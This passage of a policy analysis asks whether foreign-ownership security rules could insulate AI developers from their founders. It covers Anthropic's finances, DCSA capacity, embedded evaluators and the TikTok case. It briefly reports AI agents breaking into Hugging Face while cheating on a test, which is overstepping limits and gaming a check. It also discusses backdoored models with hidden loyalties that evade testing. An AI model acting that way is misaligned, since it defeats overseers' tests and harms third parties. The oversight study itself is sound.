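AI developers do have one product that fits the old rules well. Since March 2025, the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built only for national security customers and restricts to people who work in classified environments. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports, citing a source, that the models can run on top secret systems. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among the department's uses of Claude.

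A court dispute over the terms of use left the arrangement unusually well documented. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it supplies the model to the department or its main contractor. It cannot then see officials' prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud companies test before operational use.

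This enclave has nearly everything that made Harrow's program separable: cleared people, closed networks and a government customer. The ordinary rules apply to it with little adjustment.

The separation between classified and commercial AI work may even grow stronger. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, an opinionated preprint, Grogan (2026) predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track built on different data. He also argues that a government holding the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies. If he is right about the split, part of the AI business will look more like Harrow.

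But most of what makes control of a developer important lies outside this enclave, including the commercial models, the training methods, the researchers and the next model. Anthropic's clearance did not stop it from later giving its founders a majority of the general vote.

Rules that insulate classified work from a company's owners also cannot keep out something already in a model's weights when they arrive. The Defense Department argued that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The court found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are opaque. But the worry is reasonable for any developer. If Calder's founder trained a hidden loyalty into a model, cleared staff would bring it into classified systems when they installed the model.

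Anthropic also offers a service for less sensitive government work, where new models usually arrive within two days of their commercial release. Individual models don't go through a separate federal security audit, because the authorization covers the computing infrastructure. This is a sensible way to protect government data, but it provides no information about the objectives the developer trained into the model.

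Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Inside the classified networks, however, the company could not technically enforce these limits or see how the Defense Department used the model. Keeping the developer from seeing this use helps protect military secrets, but it also removes one possible witness if officials misuse the model.

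### Insulating decisions instead of information

Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply that FOCI agreements hide documents from owners but also have proxy holders make decisions in their place. A law could let Calder's founder see everything in her company but require someone else's consent for a few important decisions. The obvious ones are when to release a model, who gets access to it, and what to train it for.

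Release is the easiest of these to supervise, because it is public and happens on a particular day. Belfield suggested in 2024 that regulators might eventually decide whether to authorize high-risk models after independent tests. The title of Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the administration's unpublished framework as a licensing system for models. Outside approval of releases is therefore no longer a remote idea. But a founder who wants to use a model for her own ends has no reason to release it. She can use it as soon as her staff can, which might be months before a rule about releases would apply.

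Access controls would catch the founder earlier, and some of the tools exist. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key so that no single person can authorize an operation on the weights. Calder could give one part to its engineers and the other to a custodian who answers to the outside directors. The founder would need both parts to copy the weights or run a version without safeguards, and she could not dismiss the custodian for refusing. This is probably the best use of the FOCI model at an AI developer, because it lets an independent person block these actions before they happen.

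The split-key arrangement has weaknesses. An engineer loyal to the founder might save an extra copy of the model during training, before the split key protects it. A custodian who sees hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them closely. The founder could also get much of what she wanted from the ordinary version of the model by making a series of requests that each look harmless.

Training aims are much harder to supervise because nobody decides them all at once. Suppose that in one year Calder releases four models, receives 300 requests for unrestricted access, and makes 20,000 changes to its training code and data. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Three outside directors could study every release, and their staff could check every access request. Neither the directors nor their staff could judge all 20,000 technical changes, and a few of those might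 be enough to give a model a hidden loyalty.

The directors could test the finished model instead. The Defense Department's evaluators do something like this when they give Claude prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with a baseline. Such tests can catch bad behavior in situations the testers thought of, but a model whose hidden loyalty appears only after a secret signal could pass them. Requiring two engineers to sign each change and keeping a record that the founder cannot alter would at least help investigators trace a problem later.

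Supervising decisions also creates a security risk that ordinary FOCI agreements mostly avoid. Those agreements protect secrets by keeping people away from them, but directors who must approve access and training need to see what they are approving, and so do their technical advisers. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, drew on 39 experts to describe the risks of giving outside evaluators access to frontier models. Every custodian or adviser Calder lets in is another person a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit, and some of the best-qualified candidates for these roles would be foreign nationals.

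## Figures: the size of AI companies and of the agency that would oversee them

Custodians, advisers and outside directors at a frontier developer would have to oversee a very large business, and an agency would have to oversee them. Anthropic's size is the easiest to establish because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares. It had $33.2 billion in revenue in the nine months to September 30, 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

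BAE Systems Inc., the US arm of the British defense group BAE Systems, is among the largest foreign-owned contractors and operates under a special security agreement. Its sales were roughly $17 billion in 2024, mostly to the US government. Anthropic took in about as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising.

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including more than half of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies. Its consumer business is much smaller. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4 percent of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for OpenAI's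 ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Google's Gemini.

Anthropic has few employees for its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts its revenue over 12 months at $6.6 million per employee, which implies around 5,000 employees. BAE Systems Inc. has around 40,000.

### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Press figures for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different things.

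The lowest figure for Anthropic's obligations, from Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, covers only future leases. Anthropic's first public prospectus, on October 26, left its table of total obligations blank, so journalists made their own estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that MarketWatch reached $807 billion by combining firm commitments with spending that might never happen. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) also calculated roughly $800 billion. Anthropic filled in the table in its amended prospectus of November 2.

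| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September 29 | Expected spending over ten years, from a confidential draft |
| $417 billion | October 26 | Future computing and infrastructure leases only |
| About $800 billion | Late October | Outside estimates based on individual deals |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Anthropic's own total of leases and purchase commitments |
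| $900.9 billion | Mid-November | Apparently an update of the same total |

About $320 billion of the November 2 total was purchase commitments, leaving about $575 billion for leases. Leases that had already begun or newer deals may explain the difference from $417 billion. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount. The best single figure is therefore about $900 billion, and Mint reports that about half of it is due through 2030.

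### Losing the government as a customer

DCSA's threat to withdraw a clearance is serious for BAE Systems Inc., but Anthropic would lose very little income. Its July 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was worth at most $200 million. If the department had paid all of that in the first nine months of 2026, the payment would have made up 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Other agencies and contractors also buy Claude, but their purchases would have to be many times larger to give DCSA as much leverage over Anthropic as it has over BAE. Anthropic's five largest customers, by contrast, provided about a quarter of its revenue.

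President Trump tried a harsher version of this threat early in 2026, when he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The company's revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. This suggests that a popular developer can survive without federal customers, but it is an imperfect test because Anthropic fought the government in court and demand was growing fast enough to hide a substantial loss of sales.

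BAE's size also weakens the threat to cut it off, but for a different reason. The company makes armored vehicles, as well as electronic warfare equipment for the F-35 fighter, so the Defense Department would disrupt its own programs by cutting it off.

Congress could replace the threat of a sales ban with fines that grow with revenue. A fine of 1 percent of annual revenue would cost Anthropic more than $400 million at its 2026 pace. A ban would hurt the company much more, but it would also hurt thousands of businesses that rely on Claude. A founder would therefore know that officials would hesitate to impose one over a late report or a disputed board vote.

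### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Under the contractors' operating manual, a company can use a proxy agreement or voting trust only if its structure and finances allow it to operate as a viable business independently of its foreign owner. Without this condition, an owner could give up its votes and still steer the company by threatening to withhold a loan. Leonardo DRS has public shareholders and its own income, with about $3.2 billion in revenue in 2024.

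Calder's founder would probably satisfy this condition, because her company does not rely on her for money. It relies on investors and on the companies that supply its chips and data centers. At a real developer, the investors and suppliers are often the same companies.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic, in turn, has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over the next seven to ten years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google both resell Claude and compete with it. According to Reuters, 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms.

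If Google wanted Anthropic to delay a product that competed with Gemini, it could apply pressure without a board seat, by being slow to offer extra computing capacity or by steering its cloud customers toward Gemini. Contracts limit such pressure, and Google would be risking its investment and a very large customer. But if Google did apply it, a proxy agreement covering the founders' votes would not help, and neither would FOCI review, since Google is American.

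Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one supplier by using four families of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It still cannot change suppliers quickly because, according to Tom's Hardware, it links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Nvidia has also become a larger shareholder by agreeing to buy $10 billion of stock in a private sale tied to the November offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

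A rule that required a developer to be financially independent of all its major suppliers would therefore be close to impossible to meet. Few companies can provide computing on this scale, and spending more on oversight would not create another. Officials could set narrower requirements. For example, they could require contracts that forbid suppliers to make computing capacity conditional on a developer's decisions about its models, and require outside directors to report any attempt to do so.

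### Whether investors would keep paying

Outside directors can refuse to release a dangerous model only if the company can afford the delay. Calder has $8 billion in annual revenue. Suppose it spends $12 billion a year and has $6 billion in the bank, enough to cover its losses for 18 months. Its new directors hold back a model they consider unsafe, some customers leave for a rival, and revenue falls to $6 billion a year. The money in the bank will then last 12 months. Unless the directors can cut costs, they will soon have to either raise more money from investors or release the model.

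Anthropic could afford to wait much longer. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30. The November offering added about $79.4 billion. If payments on its computing commitments through 2030 were spread evenly, the cash, investments and offering proceeds would together cover nearly two years of them.

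But Anthropic's revenue could fall much faster than its bills. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that usage-based sales made up about 80 percent of first-half revenue, while many of the company's computing contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The prospectus warns that the company may need more financing "sooner than expected," according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

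It is unclear whether investors would provide capital if government-approved directors controlled the company. After a clash between Anthropic and the administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research, because developers might hesitate to release models that officials could then restrict. This is one analyst's prediction, and demand for the stock offering suggests that intervention may not deter investors. They ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, although they knew about the clashes and had little say over the board.

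The offering is weaker evidence about imposed insulation, however, because Anthropic's investors were trusting founders who had built the company and still held a great deal of its stock. Investors may also have expected safety to cost them little. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, but he said this on the first day of trading, after investors had set their price.

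Nervous investors would probably still buy shares, but at a lower price. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $80 billion by selling about 5 percent of its shares. If the appointment of new directors lowered the valuation to $1 trillion, it would have to sell 8 percent. The extra dilution would cost existing shareholders, but the company would still raise the money. A smaller developer with less cash might not, and if only some developers had to accept insulation, investors would tend to move their money to the others.

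### DCSA's workload

DCSA already has more companies to inspect than it can manage. *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that DCSA is responsible for more than 12,500 cleared facilities. DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. The table gives its resources for this work by fiscal year.

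| Fiscal year | Staff | Spending | Security reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 400 | $109.4 million | 49 |
| 2022 | 412 | $103.7 million | 2,775 |
| 2023 | 394 | $102.8 million | 3,618 |
| 2024 | 403 | $139.0 million | 4,692 |
| 2025 | 479 | $163.2 million | 4,634 |

The pandemic explains the low numbers of reviews in 2021 and 2022, but DCSA also fell short in 2023, when Defense Department guidance called for reviews at 9,611 facilities and the agency completed about 38 percent of that number. The guidance calls for a yearly review of every facility under a FOCI agreement, yet DCSA says one of its main risks is FOCI facilities going more than 18 months without a review. Its officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many security weaknesses for each year a review is delayed.

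In 2023 DCSA asked for more staff. Its preferred option would have added 436 field staff and managers, more than doubling the workforce. By September 2025, the Defense Department office that oversees DCSA had adopted none of the options, and its officials complained that the request lacked data and a clear link to requirements. DCSA gained 76 people in 2025, but 42 of them went to headquarters, partly to prepare for the proposed rule on uncleared defense contractors.

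DCSA staff also told GAO that they had trouble searching the main database, and that the spreadsheet headquarters sends them every two weeks was of limited use for spotting trends. A center that DCSA set up to relieve its regional offices had 11 government employees and 47 contractors for about 5,000 lower-risk facilities. Participants in all 12 of GAO's focus groups criticized the center. DCSA is building a new database but has not consistently consulted the people who will use it. The Defense Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.

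The trade associations in CODSIA used these findings in their July 2026 comments on the proposed rule. They asked the Defense Department to confirm that DCSA had enough trained staff, publish expected review times, and run a pilot before applying the rule widely. The associations have an interest in stressing delays because their members would have to wait for DCSA's decisions, but GAO, which has no such interest, reached a similar view of the agency's capacity.

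GAO's audit mostly concerns routine security, such as training, record-keeping and classified material that ends up on the wrong computer. It doesn't measure how well DCSA supervises outside directors or how well it judges a company's business decisions, but it suggests that DCSA could not also oversee frontier developers with its present staff.

### A few very large agreements

Defenders of the comparison can answer that such a law would cover few frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would be most of the US companies covered, and even a broad definition might add only a handful more. DCSA's backlog comes from thousands of facilities, most of them much simpler than an AI developer.

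If Congress gave each of the five developers a permanent team of 20, the office would need 100 people. DCSA spends about $340,000 a year per staff member on industrial security, including contractors and computer systems. At that rate, the office would cost $34 million a year. AI specialists are more expensive. At four times the rate, the office would cost $136 million a year, little more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in 2026. Congress could make the developers cover this cost, just as the main regulator of national banks charges the banks it supervises. That regulator also permanently assigns examiners to the largest banks.

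Outside directors can be useful even at a very large company. Part-time directors already sit on the boards of companies as large as Alphabet, with staff and auditors to help them. Three directors could not oversee a company that size alone, but a law could require a larger number and give them a budget.

Finding directors would be harder than paying them. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, many potential directors will own some through a pension or an index fund. Congress would have to relax the proxy template's ban on ties to the company so that people with small holdings, as well as ordinary customers, could serve. That seems reasonable, since neither tie gives a person much reason to favor the founders.

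The amount of work to inspect may grow faster than any agency can hire. Anthropic reports that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and lines of code are a crude measure of work, but a team of 20 inspectors could read only a small sample of that output. They would need help from AI systems, and the most capable would probably come from the developer they were inspecting or from one of its rivals.

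## Calendars: how often models change and how often agreements are reviewed

Inspectors at a frontier developer would also have to decide when to inspect. Most deadlines in the FOCI rules are a month or a year apart, which suits a company like Harrow Signal, whose radar designs and owner change slowly. AI developers release new models every few weeks and use them internally before release.

### The two calendars

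The main fixed date in a FOCI agreement is the yearly meeting between DCSA and the company's security committee, where they also consider whether the company's security controls need adjusting. The eCFR text of the directive sets one meeting a year as a minimum, so DCSA could meet a developer more often without a rule change.

Decisions about access to the most sensitive information have a shorter timetable. The agency in charge of the information has 30 days to agree or refuse. An agency that needs more facts must ask for them within those 30 days and then send DCSA a written update every 30 days until it decides. The directive does not limit the number of updates.

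It also sets no deadline for negotiating the agreement itself. The proposed rule for larger defense contractors has a 90-day deadline, but only for carrying out measures already agreed, and CODSIA wants that deadline to depend on the risk. The closest example from an AI developer is Anthropic's facility clearance. DCSA vetted the company for 18 months, though a clearance involves more than ownership.

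The table lists Anthropic's 2026 launches beside events in an invented case. In that case, Harrow holds its annual meeting on February 2, and DCSA asks another agency the same day to approve access to intelligence. The launch dates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Announcements*.

| Month | Anthropic's launches | Harrow's reviews (invented) |
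|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | Annual meeting; request for approval (2nd) |
| March | None | Agency asks for more information (4th) |
| April | Opus 4.7 (16th) | Agency sends an update (3rd) |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | Agency agrees (3rd) |
| June | Fable 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | None |
| July | Opus 5 (24th) | None |
| August | None | None |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | None |
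| October | Haiku 5.5 | None |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | None |
| February 2027 | | Next annual meeting |

Anthropic launched models on at least 12 days between February 5 and November 9, or about once every 25 days. Three of those launches came while the other agency was considering Harrow's request, and all 12 fell between two annual meetings.

Some of these launches matter much less than others. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* lists higher speed and lower prices among the changes in the November models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while only organizations Anthropic has verified can use Mythos. For someone worried about misuse, the decision about who gets Mythos may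 matter more than the launch.

### How often the lead changes

Anthropic's rivals are moving at a similar speed. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into a single index of how capable language models are. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took first place on this index, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead changes about seven times between annual reviews and about 11 times during an 18-month vetting.

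These figures overstate the turnover somewhat, because Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small. Epoch estimates that several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as it adds tests. In its July figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, but in its September update, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Both gaps are well within the margin of error.

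The lead also changes hands between companies less often than between models. The September update lists 13 successive leading models since September 2024, ten of them from OpenAI. Seven of the 12 changes replaced one OpenAI model with another, so a different company took the lead only five times in 21 months.

A change in which company leads is weak evidence of the risk at any one company. If a rival overtook Calder, Calder's founder would still have the same model. She could also become more dangerous while the ranking stayed the same, for example by having her staff remove the safeguards from an existing model or let it control more of the company's computers.

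Epoch's estimate of the overall trend is a better guide to how quickly a review goes out of date. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in May 2024, and o1, the much stronger reasoning model it released that December. A plan that Calder's directors approved for a model like GPT-4o could therefore be governing one like o1 by the next annual meeting. The score measures ability on tests, but a founder's opportunities also depend on who can use the model and what it is allowed to do.

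### Why release is too late

A review on the day of release would miss whatever the model had already done inside the company. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it said that a team of AI agents running an earlier version had already rewritten a critical production service in another programming language. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new service starts about 26 times faster. An unreleased model had therefore changed software that Anthropic relied on, apparently with good results.

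Selected outsiders may get early access too. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release.

Internal use can also go badly wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Requiring approval for public releases would not have prevented this.

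Suppose Calder finishes training a model on March 1, gives it to its engineers on March 8, lets it change the company's main software on April 1, and releases it on June 1. An official who first examines it on June 1 is 85 days behind the engineers. Under the June 2026 executive order, companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but even that access might begin after the model had started changing Calder's software. It would make more sense to require approval when staff first use a model, when it gets power over important systems, and when anyone wants to run it without safeguards.

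### Slow votes and fast approvals

Frequent model changes do not make an annual review too slow for ownership itself. A proxy agreement that gave the founder's votes to proxy holders in January would still do so in December, however many models Calder had trained since. The annual meeting would also cover the same questions, such as whether the founder had pressured the proxy holders and whether they still had no ties to her.

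Ownership sometimes changes quickly. CODSIA acknowledges that voting rights, investors' rights and board seats may change while a company is carrying out a contract. Anthropic's founders gained their controlling share around the time of its stock market listing. But these changes produce documents that a company can send to officials right away. Officials can therefore review the agreements that insulate a company from foreign owners once a year, as long as the company has to report important changes between reviews.

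Plans for protecting a model and lists of who may use it go out of date much sooner. The FOCI rules already let DCSA put such details in supplements, which the eCFR text describes as a way to adapt to changing circumstances without renegotiating the whole agreement. Harrow's plans for its networks and foreign visitors are such supplements.

Calder's main agreement could specify who votes the founder's shares, and a supplement could list the people who may use unreleased models and the requests that need an outside custodian's approval. But if Calder finished a model every 25 days and officials took 30 days to approve each amendment, officials would still be reviewing the list for one model when Calder finished the next.

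Officials could avoid this by approving categories instead of individual models. There is a precedent in the rules for sensitive information, which let an agency approve a company's access for one contract, a whole program, or all future needs in the same category. The approval normally lasts as long as the company remains eligible and still needs the information for its work. Officials reconsider it if they receive adverse information, identify a new threat, learn of a material change in foreign influence, or find that the company's security compliance is no longer satisfactory.

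A supplement for Calder could similarly cover every model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The next such model would come under the same restrictions as soon as it finished training. Officials would conduct another review if it failed a safety test, or if Calder wanted to use it in a new way, such as letting it alter its own training code.

Someone would still have to decide each model's category, and Calder's own staff would probably run the first tests. Even tests run honestly are hard to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, said it is "very difficult" to learn much from results outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said results vary more when evaluators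 test several AI agents working together. Developers increasingly use models this way internally, so categories based on test scores would need a generous margin for error.

The agreement would also have to settle what Calder could do while officials were still deciding. Under a special security agreement, a company cannot see another agency's sensitive information until that agency agrees. CODSIA wants the proposed contracting rule to do nearly the opposite and let an award or extension go ahead if the company has sent complete papers on time and DCSA has found no risk that can't be reduced. That is sensible for a routine contract extension, but it could give Calder's founder weeks with a new model before anyone had approved her access. Making everyone wait would leave an expensive model idle while rivals kept working. Calder could instead let staff use the model with its safeguards on and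 logs running, and hold back unrestricted access until officials had decided.

In an emergency, officials can act before the next scheduled FOCI review. In June 2026, a government order led to an 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models. But an agency that acts only in emergencies still relies on someone to alert it when one begins.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who works at the company every day might notice a problem months before an annual meeting. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes this as a promise of access comparable to an employee's. Later that month, executives of both companies and four others signed a White House document with a looser commitment to work with an independent auditor or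 evaluator.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic would pay directly. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. DCSA would probably reject a proxy holder with similar business ties.

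On October 15, Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees received desks, company equipment, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or privileged conversations with lawyers. They also cannot normally see the models' design, because Anthropic fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies. Anthropic can require METR to remove a few categories of information fixed in advance, but it cannot veto METR's reports, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

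METR has more freedom than Anthropic's other evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

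OpenAI took longer and was still finalizing contracts in October. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

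Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI gives each evaluator only the access its assessment needs.

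These arrangements address timing better than an annual meeting could. Anthropic had evaluators in place 33 days after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. But Apollo's four months are short. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a developer would launch about five more models in that time, and OpenAI has no obligation to renew the voluntary pilot.

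The evaluators are also looking mainly for a different danger. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers' intentions, but a model that Calder's founder had trained to serve her secretly would be doing what at least one of its developers intended. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to addressing this problem because METR can also report on the company's practices and incidents. An agreement for Calder would have to explicitly require evaluators to examine what senior executives requested from unreleased models.

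Evaluators could publish what they found, but they could not cancel the founder's access or dismiss her. Proxy holders could do both, but they might meet only four times a year. The two roles would work better together, because an evaluator who saw in the logs that the founder was using an unrestricted model to plan a hacking campaign could call the proxy holders that day, and they could lock her out before their next scheduled meeting.

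He would also need to hear from employees. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Calder's agreement could let evaluators report such conversations to the proxy holders in confidence and bar the company from punishing the employees involved.

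## Comparable cases: TikTok and US Steel

Calder's agreement would need directors whom the government trusts and outsiders who can inspect the company's software. In 2022, TikTok's Chinese owner offered the US government both, although TikTok did no classified work. In 2025, the government obtained a veto over plant closures and other business decisions at US Steel, also without relying on a classified contract. These cases are good evidence that insulation can work when something other than classified work triggers it. But in both cases the government's power came from foreign ownership, which Calder would not have.

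### A separate company inside TikTok

TikTok shows short videos to about 170 million Americans, and an algorithm chooses what each person sees. Its parent, ByteDance, has large operations in China, where the law requires it to cooperate with the government's intelligence work. US officials feared that Beijing could use the app to collect Americans' data or secretly change what they watched.

CFIUS could investigate because ByteDance had bought a similar app, Musical.ly, before relaunching TikTok in the United States in 2018. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court put the case on hold so that the Biden administration could try to negotiate something short of a sale.

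The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), the record of a later lawsuit, contains ByteDance's draft agreement of August 23, 2022. Under the draft, a new company called TikTok U.S. Data Security would control access to Americans' data, moderate content that involved such data, and help outsiders inspect the software. The new company would belong to TikTok's California company but have its own staff and offices. ByteDance would have to fund it and license it the necessary technology, but could try to influence its management only where the agreement allowed.

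Three "security directors" would make up the whole board. Each would have to be a US citizen with no other nationality, live in the United States, hold or be eligible for a clearance, and have no past or present ties to ByteDance. Government agencies would have 21 days to reject a nominee. According to Lawfare, the board would report to CFIUS, not ByteDance.

Much of this resembled the FOCI rules, including a definition of control that covered power "whether or not exercised." In some respects it was stricter. Ama Adams, a lawyer quoted by Ropes & Gray (2023), considered the inspection rights and the outside monitor fairly typical of government agreements, but had never seen such strong language about a company's allegiance to the United States.

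Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and inspect the source code. CyberScoop explains that Oracle would also build the app from this code and deliver it to the app stores, so ByteDance could not substitute different code after the inspection. If TikTok broke the data-handling rules or used code that Oracle had not reviewed, the government could temporarily shut down the service.

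### Why officials refused

Officials rejected the draft, and the federal appeals court in Washington later summarized their reasons. Some data about Americans would still have gone to China, and ByteDance executives would still have had some control over the US business. Officials doubted that the new company's staff would resist Chinese pressure passed on through ByteDance. They also doubted that they could detect violations, so they would have had to trust ByteDance.

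The code inspection was also less reassuring than it sounds. In a letter to TikTok's current US company, Senator Markey (2026) cited a Justice Department official's declaration that the algorithms contained an estimated two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. The draft allowed 180 days for the initial review. To read all the code in that time, Oracle would have had to review about 11 million lines a day while ByteDance kept writing more. TikTok replied that Oracle could speed up the review with standard industry methods.

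Officials also argued that faster review would not be enough, because China could still misuse the app's ordinary commercial features even if Oracle checked every line of code. The code for a video promotion tool looks the same whether an employee uses it to promote a singer or a government's propaganda. An inspector at Calder would face a similar problem, because the founder could ask an unaltered model to plan a hacking campaign.

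TikTok called the shutdown power unprecedented in a CFIUS agreement. Officials replied that they could use it only for certain violations, not whenever they judged the app dangerous.

TikTok had reasonable complaints. In a statement in the second volume of the appendix published by the U.S. Supreme Court (2024), Steven Weber, one of TikTok's experts, judged the proposed data controls much stronger than those at other social media companies, including American ones. He also pointed out that a senior intelligence official had admitted having no information that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. Dayton Daily News reports that, according to TikTok's lawyers, CFIUS stopped substantive negotiations after receiving the draft. Nobody tested the full arrangement, so its rejection is evidence of how little officials trusted ByteDance, but only weak evidence that the safeguards would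 have failed.

The appeals court deferred to the officials' judgment and added that involving the government in the daily operations of a major communications platform would raise free-speech questions that a sale would avoid. Calder could face the same argument if government-approved directors decided what its public model may say. The argument would be weaker if those directors decided only who may use a model without safeguards.

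### Congress orders a sale

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act made it illegal from January 19, 2025, to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture." A sale qualified only if the president determined that it would end control by a foreign adversary and rule out any operational relationship between the US business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

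The act also lets the president designate other apps with more than a million monthly users, but only if China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls them. A president could not use it against an American who owned an equally influential app.

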